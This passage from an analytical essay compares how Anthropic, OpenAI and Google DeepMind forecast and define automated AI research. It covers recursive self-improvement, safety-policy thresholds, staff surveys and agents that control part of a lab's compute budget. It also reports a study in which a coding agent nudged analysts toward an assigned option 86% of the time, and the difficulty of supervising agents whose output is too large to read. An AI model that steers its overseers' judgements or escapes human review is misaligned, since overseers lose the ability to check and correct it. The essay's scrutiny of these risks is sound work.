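| Essay, by June 2026 | Country of geniuses | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Likely, if scaling laws hold |

Amodei put the wait for powerful AI at "1–2 years" in January and "a year or two" in June. These are round numbers given only five months apart, so they are weak evidence that the forecast is slipping. If Amodei were still saying "a year or two" in 2028, the forecasts as a group would have been badly wrong, even though no single statement would have failed. The March 2025 announcement is the easiest to hold Anthropic to, and it is less cautious than anything Amodei wrote in the essays.

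Anthropic's most recent major statement is its S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. This is a large change of emphasis from 2024, when Amodei discussed AI that builds better AI mainly in a footnote.

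### Jack Clark's forecast: AI that builds its successor

In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark gave a 60% or higher chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026.

Clark argues that AI research is mostly engineering. Every few years someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The rest of the time, researchers make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. Clark thinks AI can already do large parts of this engineering, perhaps all of it. If so, it could keep improving itself without brilliant ideas, though more slowly than with them.

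Some of his best evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. AI did less well at improving small open models on a set of benchmarks, where the versions made by the best agents scored 25% to 28% and those made by human researchers scored 51%.

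All these tasks come with a score to improve. Clark acknowledges that choosing what to try may be a different skill, which is why he gave only a 30% chance for 2027. He thought research needed some creativity, which AI had not yet shown "in a transformative and major way".

The event is narrower than powerful AI because it concerns only AI R&D. A system that built its own successor would count even if it wrote bad novels and knew no biology. Clark's standard is also stricter about human help. A system can ask for clarification, as an employee would, and still qualify as powerful AI, whereas Clark's phrase is "no-human-involved". Suppose a model spends four months building its successor, and a researcher twice tells it which of two designs to pursue. The model would show the independence Amodei asks for but would not meet Clark's standard.

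Powerful AI still seems unlikely to arrive long before Clark's event. Millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners at programming, mathematics and engineering should be able to do most of what Anthropic's researchers do. If they could also do it without human help, powerful AI could not be more likely than Clark's event by any given date. Clark's 30% for 2027 would then imply a fairly small chance of powerful AI by early 2027, when Anthropic had said it expected it. The two forecasts are compatible only if powerful AI would still need people for some part of AI research, such as choosing the research direction.

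In January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "may be only 1–2 years away" from nearly the same event, a point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next. That is earlier than Clark's forecast, but Amodei gave no probability, so it is unclear whether they disagree.

Clark's forecast is better than most of Anthropic's because it has a probability and a final date. If the probability is exactly 60%, the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Clark also says that if the event doesn't happen by that date, he would conclude that current methods have some fundamental deficiency that people will have to invent a way around.

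The event is less clear, because Clark describes it in two ways. Near the start, it is a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end, it is a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Someone could judge from test results that a system meets the first description. The second seems to require a demonstration, which might cost billions of dollars and which a cautious company might refuse to attempt. Clark also expects a proof of concept with a smaller model within a year or two, which people could easily mistake for the forecast event.

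### The research thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic has also described AI systems that do research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays a similar role to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. From March 2025 until early 2026, the policy had two capability thresholds for AI R&D.

A model would reach the lower threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. It estimated that effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of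 growth in one would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

The lower threshold, which required an AI to "fully automate" the job of an entry-level researcher, was much stricter than OpenAI's definition of a research intern. OpenAI's intern works under human direction on well-defined tasks. To reach the lower threshold, an AI must also do the poorly defined parts of the job, such as noticing that a colleague's results look odd. An agent that did nine-tenths of the job would not reach it, even though it would change how many junior researchers the company needed.

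Anthropic first relied largely on automated tests to judge this. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model was doing so well on most of them that they could no longer rule the threshold out. The company therefore leaned on surveys of its own staff, which it reported in the models' system cards:

- Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: none of 18 staff, most of them among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, thought the model had crossed the threshold. Two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.
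- Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: none of 16 thought that three months of work on the surrounding tools would turn it into a replacement. Their estimates of the productivity gain ran from 30% to 700%.
- Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: one of 18 thought Anthropic already had a replacement, and four gave it even odds after three months of such work.

The samples are very small, and the respondents work for the company that the threshold would constrain. They also seem to have understood the question differently. Anthropic suspected that the April numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. This may be right, since "fully automate" is easy to read too loosely. But if a company follows up mainly on the answers that would trigger its own safeguards, the follow-up will tend to lower the numbers.

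Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a larger poll with an easier question. In March, 130 employees from the company's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that AI progress had passed the higher threshold of double speed. Anthropic notes that people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and more output per person does not create more chips for experiments.

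Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version no longer uses the entry-level researcher as a threshold, though it keeps a test based on whether two years of progress happen in one. The company also dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models.

Anthropic had several reasons. It could not show convincingly whether its models were above or below a threshold. Amodei had complained in January that the company kept drawing lines in the policy that seemed important beforehand and "turn out to be silly in retrospect". The company also thinks that if one developer pauses alone, this mostly changes who is in the lead. In June, it said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

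Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he worried about danger rising gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In a related criticism of the October prospectus, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that the company will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause are stronger than its reasons for dropping the junior researcher threshold. It is frustrating when staff can't agree on whether a model has met a threshold, but their disagreement is informative. Outsiders could have followed the number of employees who think a model could replace a junior colleague, and they can understand what it means when that number goes from none to one. It is much harder for them to work out how much AI has accelerated its own progress, because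 they would need to know how quickly AI would have progressed without its help.

That test may soon matter. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic considered itself close to a threshold of "drastically accelerated" progress ("progreso drásticamente acelerado"). Two months earlier, ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) had reported that Claude was doing 26% of the work of developing new models.

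### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025, a few days after Anthropic sent its submission to the White House, Amodei made a forecast that looked much easier to check. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted to make.

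The forecast has a number and a time frame, between June and September 2025, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Most listeners probably took "the code" to mean code in general, especially since he went on to talk about "a world" in which AI writes nearly all of it.

Later statements mostly concern Anthropic. In October 2025, Amodei said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. In January 2026, Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. In June, Amodei wrote that AI wrote "most of the code at major AI companies", which is a weaker claim than 90% and covers only a small part of the software industry. He would probably have made a stronger claim if AI had been writing 90% of the world's code since the previous September.

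Even within Anthropic, estimates of how much code Claude writes depend on what counts as code. *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had been saying 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code, which are often used once and thrown away. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include some automatically generated code.

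Amodei didn't specify whether his forecast covered all code or only merged code. Suppose that in one month Anthropic merges 100,000 lines of code, of which Claude wrote 80,000. Claude also writes 150,000 lines of throwaway scripts that month, and people write 5,000. Claude's share is then 80% of the merged code but 90% of all the code (230,000 of 255,000 lines). Claude's actual share of merged code at Anthropic may still have been below 90% eight months after the last date in the forecast.

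Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, a year after the end of Amodei's window, according to a prospectus figure reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Montoro notes that Anthropic doesn't say what counts as a contribution. If it means merged code, Claude's share has risen since May, but if it includes scripts, the share may not have changed much since Amodei's statement in October 2025.

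Another pair of figures has the same problem. In June, Anthropic said that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The prospectus says that each engineer contributed more than 45 times the 2024 amount in the third quarter of 2026. Output may have grown more than fivefold in a few months, since newer models can work for longer on their own. But the company may also have switched from merged code to a broader count, or from the typical engineer to an average pulled up by a few very heavy users. Anthropic warned in June that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

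Writers who repeat these figures sometimes misstate what the figures measure. Rentier Digital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* treats the 80% figure for merged code at Anthropic as fulfilling Amodei's forecast, but he had said 90% and had not limited the forecast to his own company. The headline of Ducellier (2026), *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, refers to Claude's own code, but the figure in the prospectus covers Anthropic's code.

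On balance, Amodei was wrong about code in general and roughly right about Anthropic, though the date depends on how the share of code written by Claude is measured. Being right about Anthropic was important because Claude's share of the company's merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and a forecast that it would stay below half would have been much further off.

But the share of lines AI writes is a weak test of how close it is to doing an engineer's job, as Amodei told Patel. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he distinguishes between writing all the code and doing "the task of a software engineer end to end", which also involves testing, managing computing resources and improving products. An engineer at Anthropic might now write no code and still spend the day deciding what Claude should build and checking whether it works.

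## Google DeepMind: a high bar for AGI and no dated research milestone

In its public statements up to early December 2026, Google DeepMind has not set a date by which AI will do a researcher's job. Clark considers it the most circumspect of the three companies and quotes its position that alignment research should be automated "when feasible".

Google DeepMind's leaders forecast AGI rather than a research milestone. Google's long-term goal is to reach AGI first, according to a Taiwanese report on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab (羅, 2026, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*). The best-known forecasts come from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, made him its chief scientist and chair of Google DeepMind (ANI, 2026, *Alphabet AI Shakeup*). Hassabis said at the time that AGI was "close at hand". His dates are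 personal estimates, whereas OpenAI says it plans around its dates.

### The case for not naming a date

The best reason for caution is that AI may still lack something nobody knows how to build. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science because their answers are easier to check. A chemist may have to make a compound to find out whether a prediction about it was right. Hassabis also thought AI could not yet come up with the question or the hypothesis. If that ability depends on a new idea, a company can't schedule it as it would the construction of a data centre.

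A public deadline also gives a company a reason to lower its standard as the date approaches. OpenAI reworded its intern goal several times and then judged the result itself. Even if every change was innocent, outsiders have to wonder whether the standard was lowered. Google's safety policy treats the automation of AI research as a danger to prepare for. A deadline could pressure the company to go ahead before its safeguards were ready, and pressure its rivals to automate research sooner.

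Hassabis's dates for AGI weaken these arguments. AGI as he defines it would have every cognitive ability that people have, so it could do an AI researcher's job. In October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, which implies an automated researcher by late 2029 at the latest. The lack of a dated research milestone therefore doesn't mean that Google DeepMind's leaders think one is far away, but it does leave outsiders with fewer forecasts to hold the company to.

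### Hassabis's definition and the Einstein test

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He includes the abilities of the most gifted people, such as Einstein, because they too had human brains, and the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. In an October interview with Ben Cohen of the *Wall Street Journal*, he said that AGI, unlike current models, would be able to think consistently and propose original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

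Hassabis suggests testing an AI's originality by giving it only what people knew before a great discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery. He has described this "Einstein test" in more than one way. In the version reported by 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, the AI gets all scientific knowledge up to 1901 and must produce, without hints, the work Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. In another version, the knowledge stops in 1911 and the AI must arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

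The later cut-off gives the AI some of the ideas Einstein built on. By 1911, he had published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. An AI with a 1901 cut-off would have to work out largely by itself that time is not absolute.

Hassabis has also asked whether an AI could invent a game as deep as Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, found a move that surprised experts, but it was playing a game that people had invented.

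The Einstein test would be hard to run. It wouldn't work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, because Gemini's training data already contains relativity. Someone would have to train a new model only on text from before relativity, and there is far less of that than modern models are trained on. If the new model failed, the cause might be too little text rather than a lack of creativity.

Scoring would be difficult too. If a thousand copies of the AI each proposed a theory and one proposed special relativity, a judge today could pick it out immediately, but a physicist in 1905 would have had to check them all. The organisers would need to decide in advance how many answers the AI could submit, and whether it would pass if it found E = mc² but kept the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light.

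The test also sets a much higher standard than most research requires. Nearly every physicist working in 1905 would have failed it. If Clark is right that AI research is mostly engineering, a system could do almost all of it without passing the Einstein test, and automated research could arrive well before Hassabis's AGI. So his AGI forecast gives a latest date for an automated researcher, but it is little help in estimating how much sooner one could arrive.

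### How Hassabis's dates moved, and Legg's did not

For a long time Hassabis said that AGI was at least five to ten years away. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, and he gave a similar estimate in January 2026. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the October interview, also gives his estimates from April and June. The table converts all these estimates into calendar dates.

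| Statement | When AGI would arrive | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | By 2030 | About 50% |
| January 2026 | By the end of the decade | About 50% |
| April 2026 | By April 2031 | Very likely |
| June 2026 | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, give or take a year | None given |
| October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None given |

In the four months from June to October, the later end of his range moved about 20 months closer, while Amodei's forecast stayed at "a year or two". Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that he kept moving his timeline closer.

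澎湃新闻 suggests that part of the reason is progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. This would be weak evidence for AGI, because Isomorphic builds specialised systems, and a system can predict how a drug binds to a protein without being able to do much else. In October the company had not yet begun its first human trial.

Hassabis became less exact about probability as his dates moved closer. His earlier 50% estimates could be scored with a rule like the Brier score, but "two to three years" could mean he is almost certain or just giving his best guess. The forecast will look wrong if there is no AGI by the end of 2029, but people may disagree about whether AGI exists by then. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes the standard as human-level cognition "across a broad range of abilities", which sounds much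 easier than matching every ability of the human mind.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder and its chief AGI scientist, has made a forecast for an easier milestone he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. What he calls "full AGI" could also match the exceptional achievements of people like Einstein. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

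In a 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median has stayed at 2028 through nearly the whole history of modern deep learning. He could have been right from the start or slow to respond to evidence, and we can't tell which from the outcome in 2028.

Minimal AGI and automated research could arrive in either order. Most people can't design a training run for a language model, so a system could match a typical person without being able to do AI research. A system could also excel at AI research and still fail at things most people find easy, such as following what happens in a film. Legg's estimate therefore can't stand in for a research milestone, which his company has never set.

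### Measuring progress without a finish line

Google DeepMind has put more work into scales for measuring AI than into milestones. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which Legg co-wrote, proposed the first of these scales. It rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. The lowest level above "No AI" is "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The paper placed the chatbots of 2023 at the Emerging level for general tasks, although narrow systems had reached much higher levels.

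Morris and colleagues rated autonomy separately, on a scale that starts with no AI. The table shows the other five levels, each with an invented example from AI research.

| Level | How people and AI divide the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and AI does routine parts | AI tidies the code for an experiment |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | AI reviews fifty papers on a training method |
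| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | They plan the experiment together |
| 4. Expert | AI leads and a person gives guidance | AI runs the project and asks for comments |
| 5. Agent | AI works entirely alone | AI runs the project and nobody steps in |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A hospital might use a Virtuoso system only as a consultant because doctors want to make the final decision. OpenAI's 2028 goal is a researcher that "can work under human supervision". If OpenAI gave separate ratings for the system's ability and the autonomy it allows, readers would know whether the system needed supervision or OpenAI had chosen to require it.

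In March 2026 the company published a second scheme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides intelligence into ten cognitive abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own knowledge), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, and see where each system falls in the range of human scores. The resulting profile might show that a model beats nearly everyone at memory but is worse than most people at learning something new.

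Google DeepMind also offered prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where it thought existing tests were weakest. Several of these abilities matter a lot in research. For example, a scientist who can't tell a solid result from a shaky one can waste months, however well they reason.

The comparison with a representative sample of adults is much closer to Legg's minimal AGI than to the Einstein test. A system could score above the median on all ten abilities, as many bright students would, and still be unable to carry out a six-month project. The scheme is useful for identifying what a model lacks, but it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

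### The research levels in Google's safety policy

Google's closest equivalent to a research milestone is in its Frontier Safety Framework, which has the same purpose as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google published the framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The September version covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and machine-learning R&D, and includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels", and this version has two for machine-learning R&D.

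- Acceleration: people have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.
- Automation: the model can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

A model could reach either level without the other. If agents made every researcher three times as productive, AI progress might speed up substantially while every team still needed its people. A model could also replace a whole team without speeding up progress, if a shortage of chips was holding the team back.

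The acceleration level depends on how much progress has already sped up, so Google could recognise it only afterwards. It is also vague, because the September version gives no number, although the February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The automation level depends on what a model can do, so tests could in principle detect it earlier. But "any team" might mean at least one team or every team, and the second would be far harder to achieve. Unlike the other companies' definitions, Google's includes a condition about cost. This is sensible, since a system that costs fifty times as much as the team it replaces would not change much.

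Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) discusses AI research as part of the risk of losing control of AI. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. This suggests that Argon was below both levels as Google worded them in September 2025. The report has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but none for AI research.

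These findings may already be out of date, because on 28 October Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced as the company's strongest model.

A month later, Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) counts four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from 13 October to 18 November. If AI had made progress substantially faster, Google would have reached its own acceleration level, which is hard to reconcile with its October finding.

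The two statements can both be true if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had sped up parts of the work. Faster model releases also don't necessarily mean faster AI progress. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are not four generations. They also came after a slow period. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the August restructuring followed delays to the company's models. A lab that is catching up can release several models in quick succession even if its research has not sped up. The October report is better evidence of whether research has sped up because it addresses the whole research process.

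Kavukcuoglu has said that AI agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. This could matter more than the release schedule. The agents decide which experiments to run, which is more than OpenAI's definition of an intern requires. But the lab has not disclosed their share of the budget, so outsiders can't tell whether this is a trial using 1% of it or whether agents control half and make many of the decisions about Gemini's development. Kavukcuoglu still considers full recursive self-improvement far away, and says Google will never withdraw human oversight completely.

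### Aletheia: rating one result at a time

Google DeepMind's mathematics research offers another way to describe what AI can do. Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini, has one part that proposes a solution, a second that looks for mistakes, and a third that revises the solution or starts again. The agent can also report that it has failed, which saves mathematicians from reading some bad proofs.

In early December 2025 the researchers tried Aletheia on about 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. After filtering the output, they had experts grade 200 candidate solutions. The experts found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't answer the intended question, usually because Aletheia had read the problem in a way that made it trivial. The remaining 13 were good solutions, but most of those problems turned out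 to have answers in the literature already.

In a passage quoted by Clark, the researchers said they thought one of the 13 answers, to problem 1051, was of "somewhat broader (mild) mathematical interest". So Aletheia produced a good answer to about 2% of the problems and a mildly interesting new one to about one in 700. During 2026, AI systems went on to solve much more important problems.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng et al., 2026) proposes rating every AI-assisted result by who did the work and how significant it is. The work can be mainly by people, by people and AI together, or essentially by AI alone. Its significance can range from negligible novelty through minor novelty, publishable research and major advance to landmark breakthrough. Feng and colleagues rated one paper, which calculated certain constants in arithmetic geometry, as publishable research essentially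 by AI alone. They claimed no major advances or landmark breakthroughs.

Keeping the ratings separate prevents a common confusion between how much the AI did and how important the result is. A headline that AI has "solved an open problem by itself" could describe a forgotten exercise that nobody had tried, and a landmark theorem proved with AI's help could have depended mainly on a person's idea.

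Unlike a milestone such as "research intern," which describes what a system can generally do, a rating covers a single existing result. Mathematicians can read the proof and the record of how people and AI produced it, then debate whether the result is a major advance. They can do this without agreeing on what a researcher is or waiting for a company to announce that it has reached a milestone.

But rating only the successes would make a system look far more reliable than it is. In the Erdős project, a rating of the single interesting solution would leave out the 137 flawed ones. A rating for autonomy can also leave out work that people did around the proof. Even where Aletheia found an Erdős solution alone, people had chosen the collection of problems and experts picked out the good answers. In AI research, a result is often a small improvement inside a company's private code, so outsiders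 would usually not have the equivalent of a proof to read.

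## How much human direction each definition allows

A laboratory could say that AI does its research whether people choose every experiment or none. People can direct research by choosing the problem, specifying the task, stepping in during the work, judging the result and deciding what happens next. An AI might take over any one of these jobs and not the others, so "autonomous" means little unless someone says which jobs the AI does.

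### The six phases of AI R&D

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. The entry closest to an AI researcher is too vague to help much. Its first listed task, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI companies, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. The authors split a task in two if they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times. They were especially careful with tasks that require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it.

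Suppose a team wants to find out whether a new way of filtering training data improves a small language model. The filter scores web pages for quality and throws away the worst fifth. The experiment would go through all six phases:

1. **Decide** covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Someone has to decide that the filter deserves a week on chips that other projects also want.

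2. **Design** covers research ideas and engineering plans. Someone has to work out how the filter will score pages and plan a fair comparison, in which some models train on filtered text and others on the same amount of unfiltered text.

3. **Build** covers code and datasets. Someone writes the filter, produces the filtered text and checks that no test questions have slipped into it.

4. **Run** covers training and testing models, keeping the hardware working and serving models to users. Someone trains three models on each kind of text, because results vary by chance, and restarts any run that crashes.

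5. **Analyze** covers making sense of experiments and models. Say the unfiltered models score 40.6%, 41.0% and 41.4% on a test, and the filtered ones score 41.3%, 41.8% and 42.3%. The average gain is 0.8 points, but the worst filtered model did slightly worse than the best unfiltered one. Someone has to judge whether the gain is real.

6. **Communicate** covers findings, feedback, progress and decisions. Someone writes up the result and recommends what to do about it.

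The team then returns to the Decide phase, where it can try the filter on a larger model, repeat the experiment or drop the idea.

Choosing the problem and deciding what happens next are part of the Decide phase. Specifying the task falls mostly under Design, and judging the result falls under Analyze. People can step in at any phase, but in an experiment like this they would probably do so most often during Build and Run.

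AI researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two years later, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's coding agents produced for its researchers.

### The definitions side by side

The table shows who does each job under each definition, based only on the definition's wording. A job can therefore be marked "not stated" even where the company has described its practice elsewhere. For example, people at OpenAI still judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't require people to do these jobs.

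| Definition | Chooses the problem | Specifies the task | Steps in during the work | Judges the result | Decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern, October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Research intern, September 2026 | Person | Person | Person | Not stated | Not stated |
| Automated AI researcher, October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody | Not stated | Not stated |
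| Automated AI researcher, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Person, as supervisor | Not stated | Not stated |
| Powerful AI | Person | Person, with questions from the AI | Person, when the AI asks | Not stated | Not stated |
| No-human-involved AI R&D | AI | AI | Nobody | AI | AI |
| OpenAI's High level | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Critical level | AI | AI | Nobody | AI | AI |
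| Anthropic's former entry-level researcher threshold | As for a human junior | As for a human junior | As for a human junior | As for a human junior | As for a human junior |
| Google's automation level | As for a human team | As for a human team | As for a human team | As for a human team | As for a human team |
| Anthropic's and Google's acceleration thresholds | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

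Three rows are entirely blank because their definitions cover how much faster or more productive research becomes, without specifying who directs it. OpenAI used "assistant" for both the 2025 intern and the High level. The word suggests that a researcher is in charge but leaves unclear which decisions the researcher makes.

A company could therefore cross an acceleration threshold while people still did all five jobs. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's case that the risks from automated R&D were low. It thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

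METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Yet when Anthropic rated its R&D work for August, it found no task that Claude did with full autonomy. People who start worrying about automated research only when humans are no longer involved might therefore start too late.

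Seven of the eleven definitions leave out who judges the result. This is a serious gap, because a system that runs experiments well but can't tell whether a gain is real or due to chance needs a person to check everything it finds.

### What people would still do in the filtering experiment

Under the September 2026 definition of an intern, a researcher thinks of the filter, sets out the comparison and hands it to the agent, which writes the code and trains the six models. The researcher corrects the agent if, for instance, it lets the filtered models train on more text than the others. At OpenAI, a researcher would also judge whether the 0.8 points were worth pursuing. An agent might meet the October 2025 wording just by writing the filter, if that saved the researcher enough time.

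An automated AI researcher would start from a larger task, such as improving the model's training data, and would presumably come up with the filter on its own. It would work alone until it delivered the project under the 2025 wording, but a person would supervise it under the 2026 wording. That supervision could mean approving every training run or reading a two-page summary at the end.

Someone would still have to give powerful AI the task. It might then ask what "improves" means, since a filter that raises scores on science questions could make the model worse at casual conversation. Once it had an answer, it could do the rest alone. The definition only requires it to carry out the tasks it is given, as a smart employee would, though a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could surely suggest its own experiments.

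Anthropic's former threshold would allow a manager to direct the AI like a junior colleague, for example by suggesting the filter, discussing the plan and reviewing the conclusions. Google's automation level would allow less human direction, because research teams usually choose many of their own experiments. The laboratory's leaders might only ask for better training data and set a budget.

Under Clark's definition and OpenAI's Critical level, people would do none of the work. The AI would notice that poor data was holding the model back, think of the filter, test it and decide whether to try it on a larger model. One of the more striking experiments that Clark cites falls short of this, because an Anthropic researcher did part of the Decide phase by giving a team of agents a research direction. The agents then worked by themselves on a problem in AI safety and found techniques that beat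 a baseline designed by people, though only at a small scale.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "We must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". This sounds close to the event that Clark, also at Anthropic, forecasts, but oversight is not quite the same as involvement. If a person watched the AI run the whole filtering experiment and never stepped in, there would be human oversight but arguably no human involvement in the research. Clark's forecast could then come true without the outcome Kaplan warns against. But "no-human-involved" might also rule out the person watching, so two people betting on the forecast would need to settle this first.

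An AI may strongly influence a decision even when a person has the final say. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with the company's coding agent. The experimenters randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have chosen the favoured one about half the time.

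This doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad mistake, since people may reasonably go along with a colleague when several answers are defensible. But the question of whether a gain of 0.8 points is real also has more than one defensible answer. If the agent presented the gain as real, the researcher might well agree, and the company would record that a person had judged the result. To show how much its researchers direct the work, a company would also need to report how often they overrule the AI.

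### Why job titles mislead

OpenAI's definition does not require the intern to learn from its supervisor. A human intern who ruins a comparison between two models by giving one more text than the other will probably not do it again, but an AI that can't carry lessons from one project to the next might need the same correction every time. In the April interview with Unsupervised Learning, Pachocki called continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, "the thing that we're building".

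Human interns also ask questions when they are confused, and their supervisors can usually read everything they write. The definition of powerful AI mentions asking for clarification, but OpenAI's definition of an intern does not. Reading everything that agents write is much harder. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. "Supervision" in such a company may mean checking a dashboard and opening whatever looks odd.

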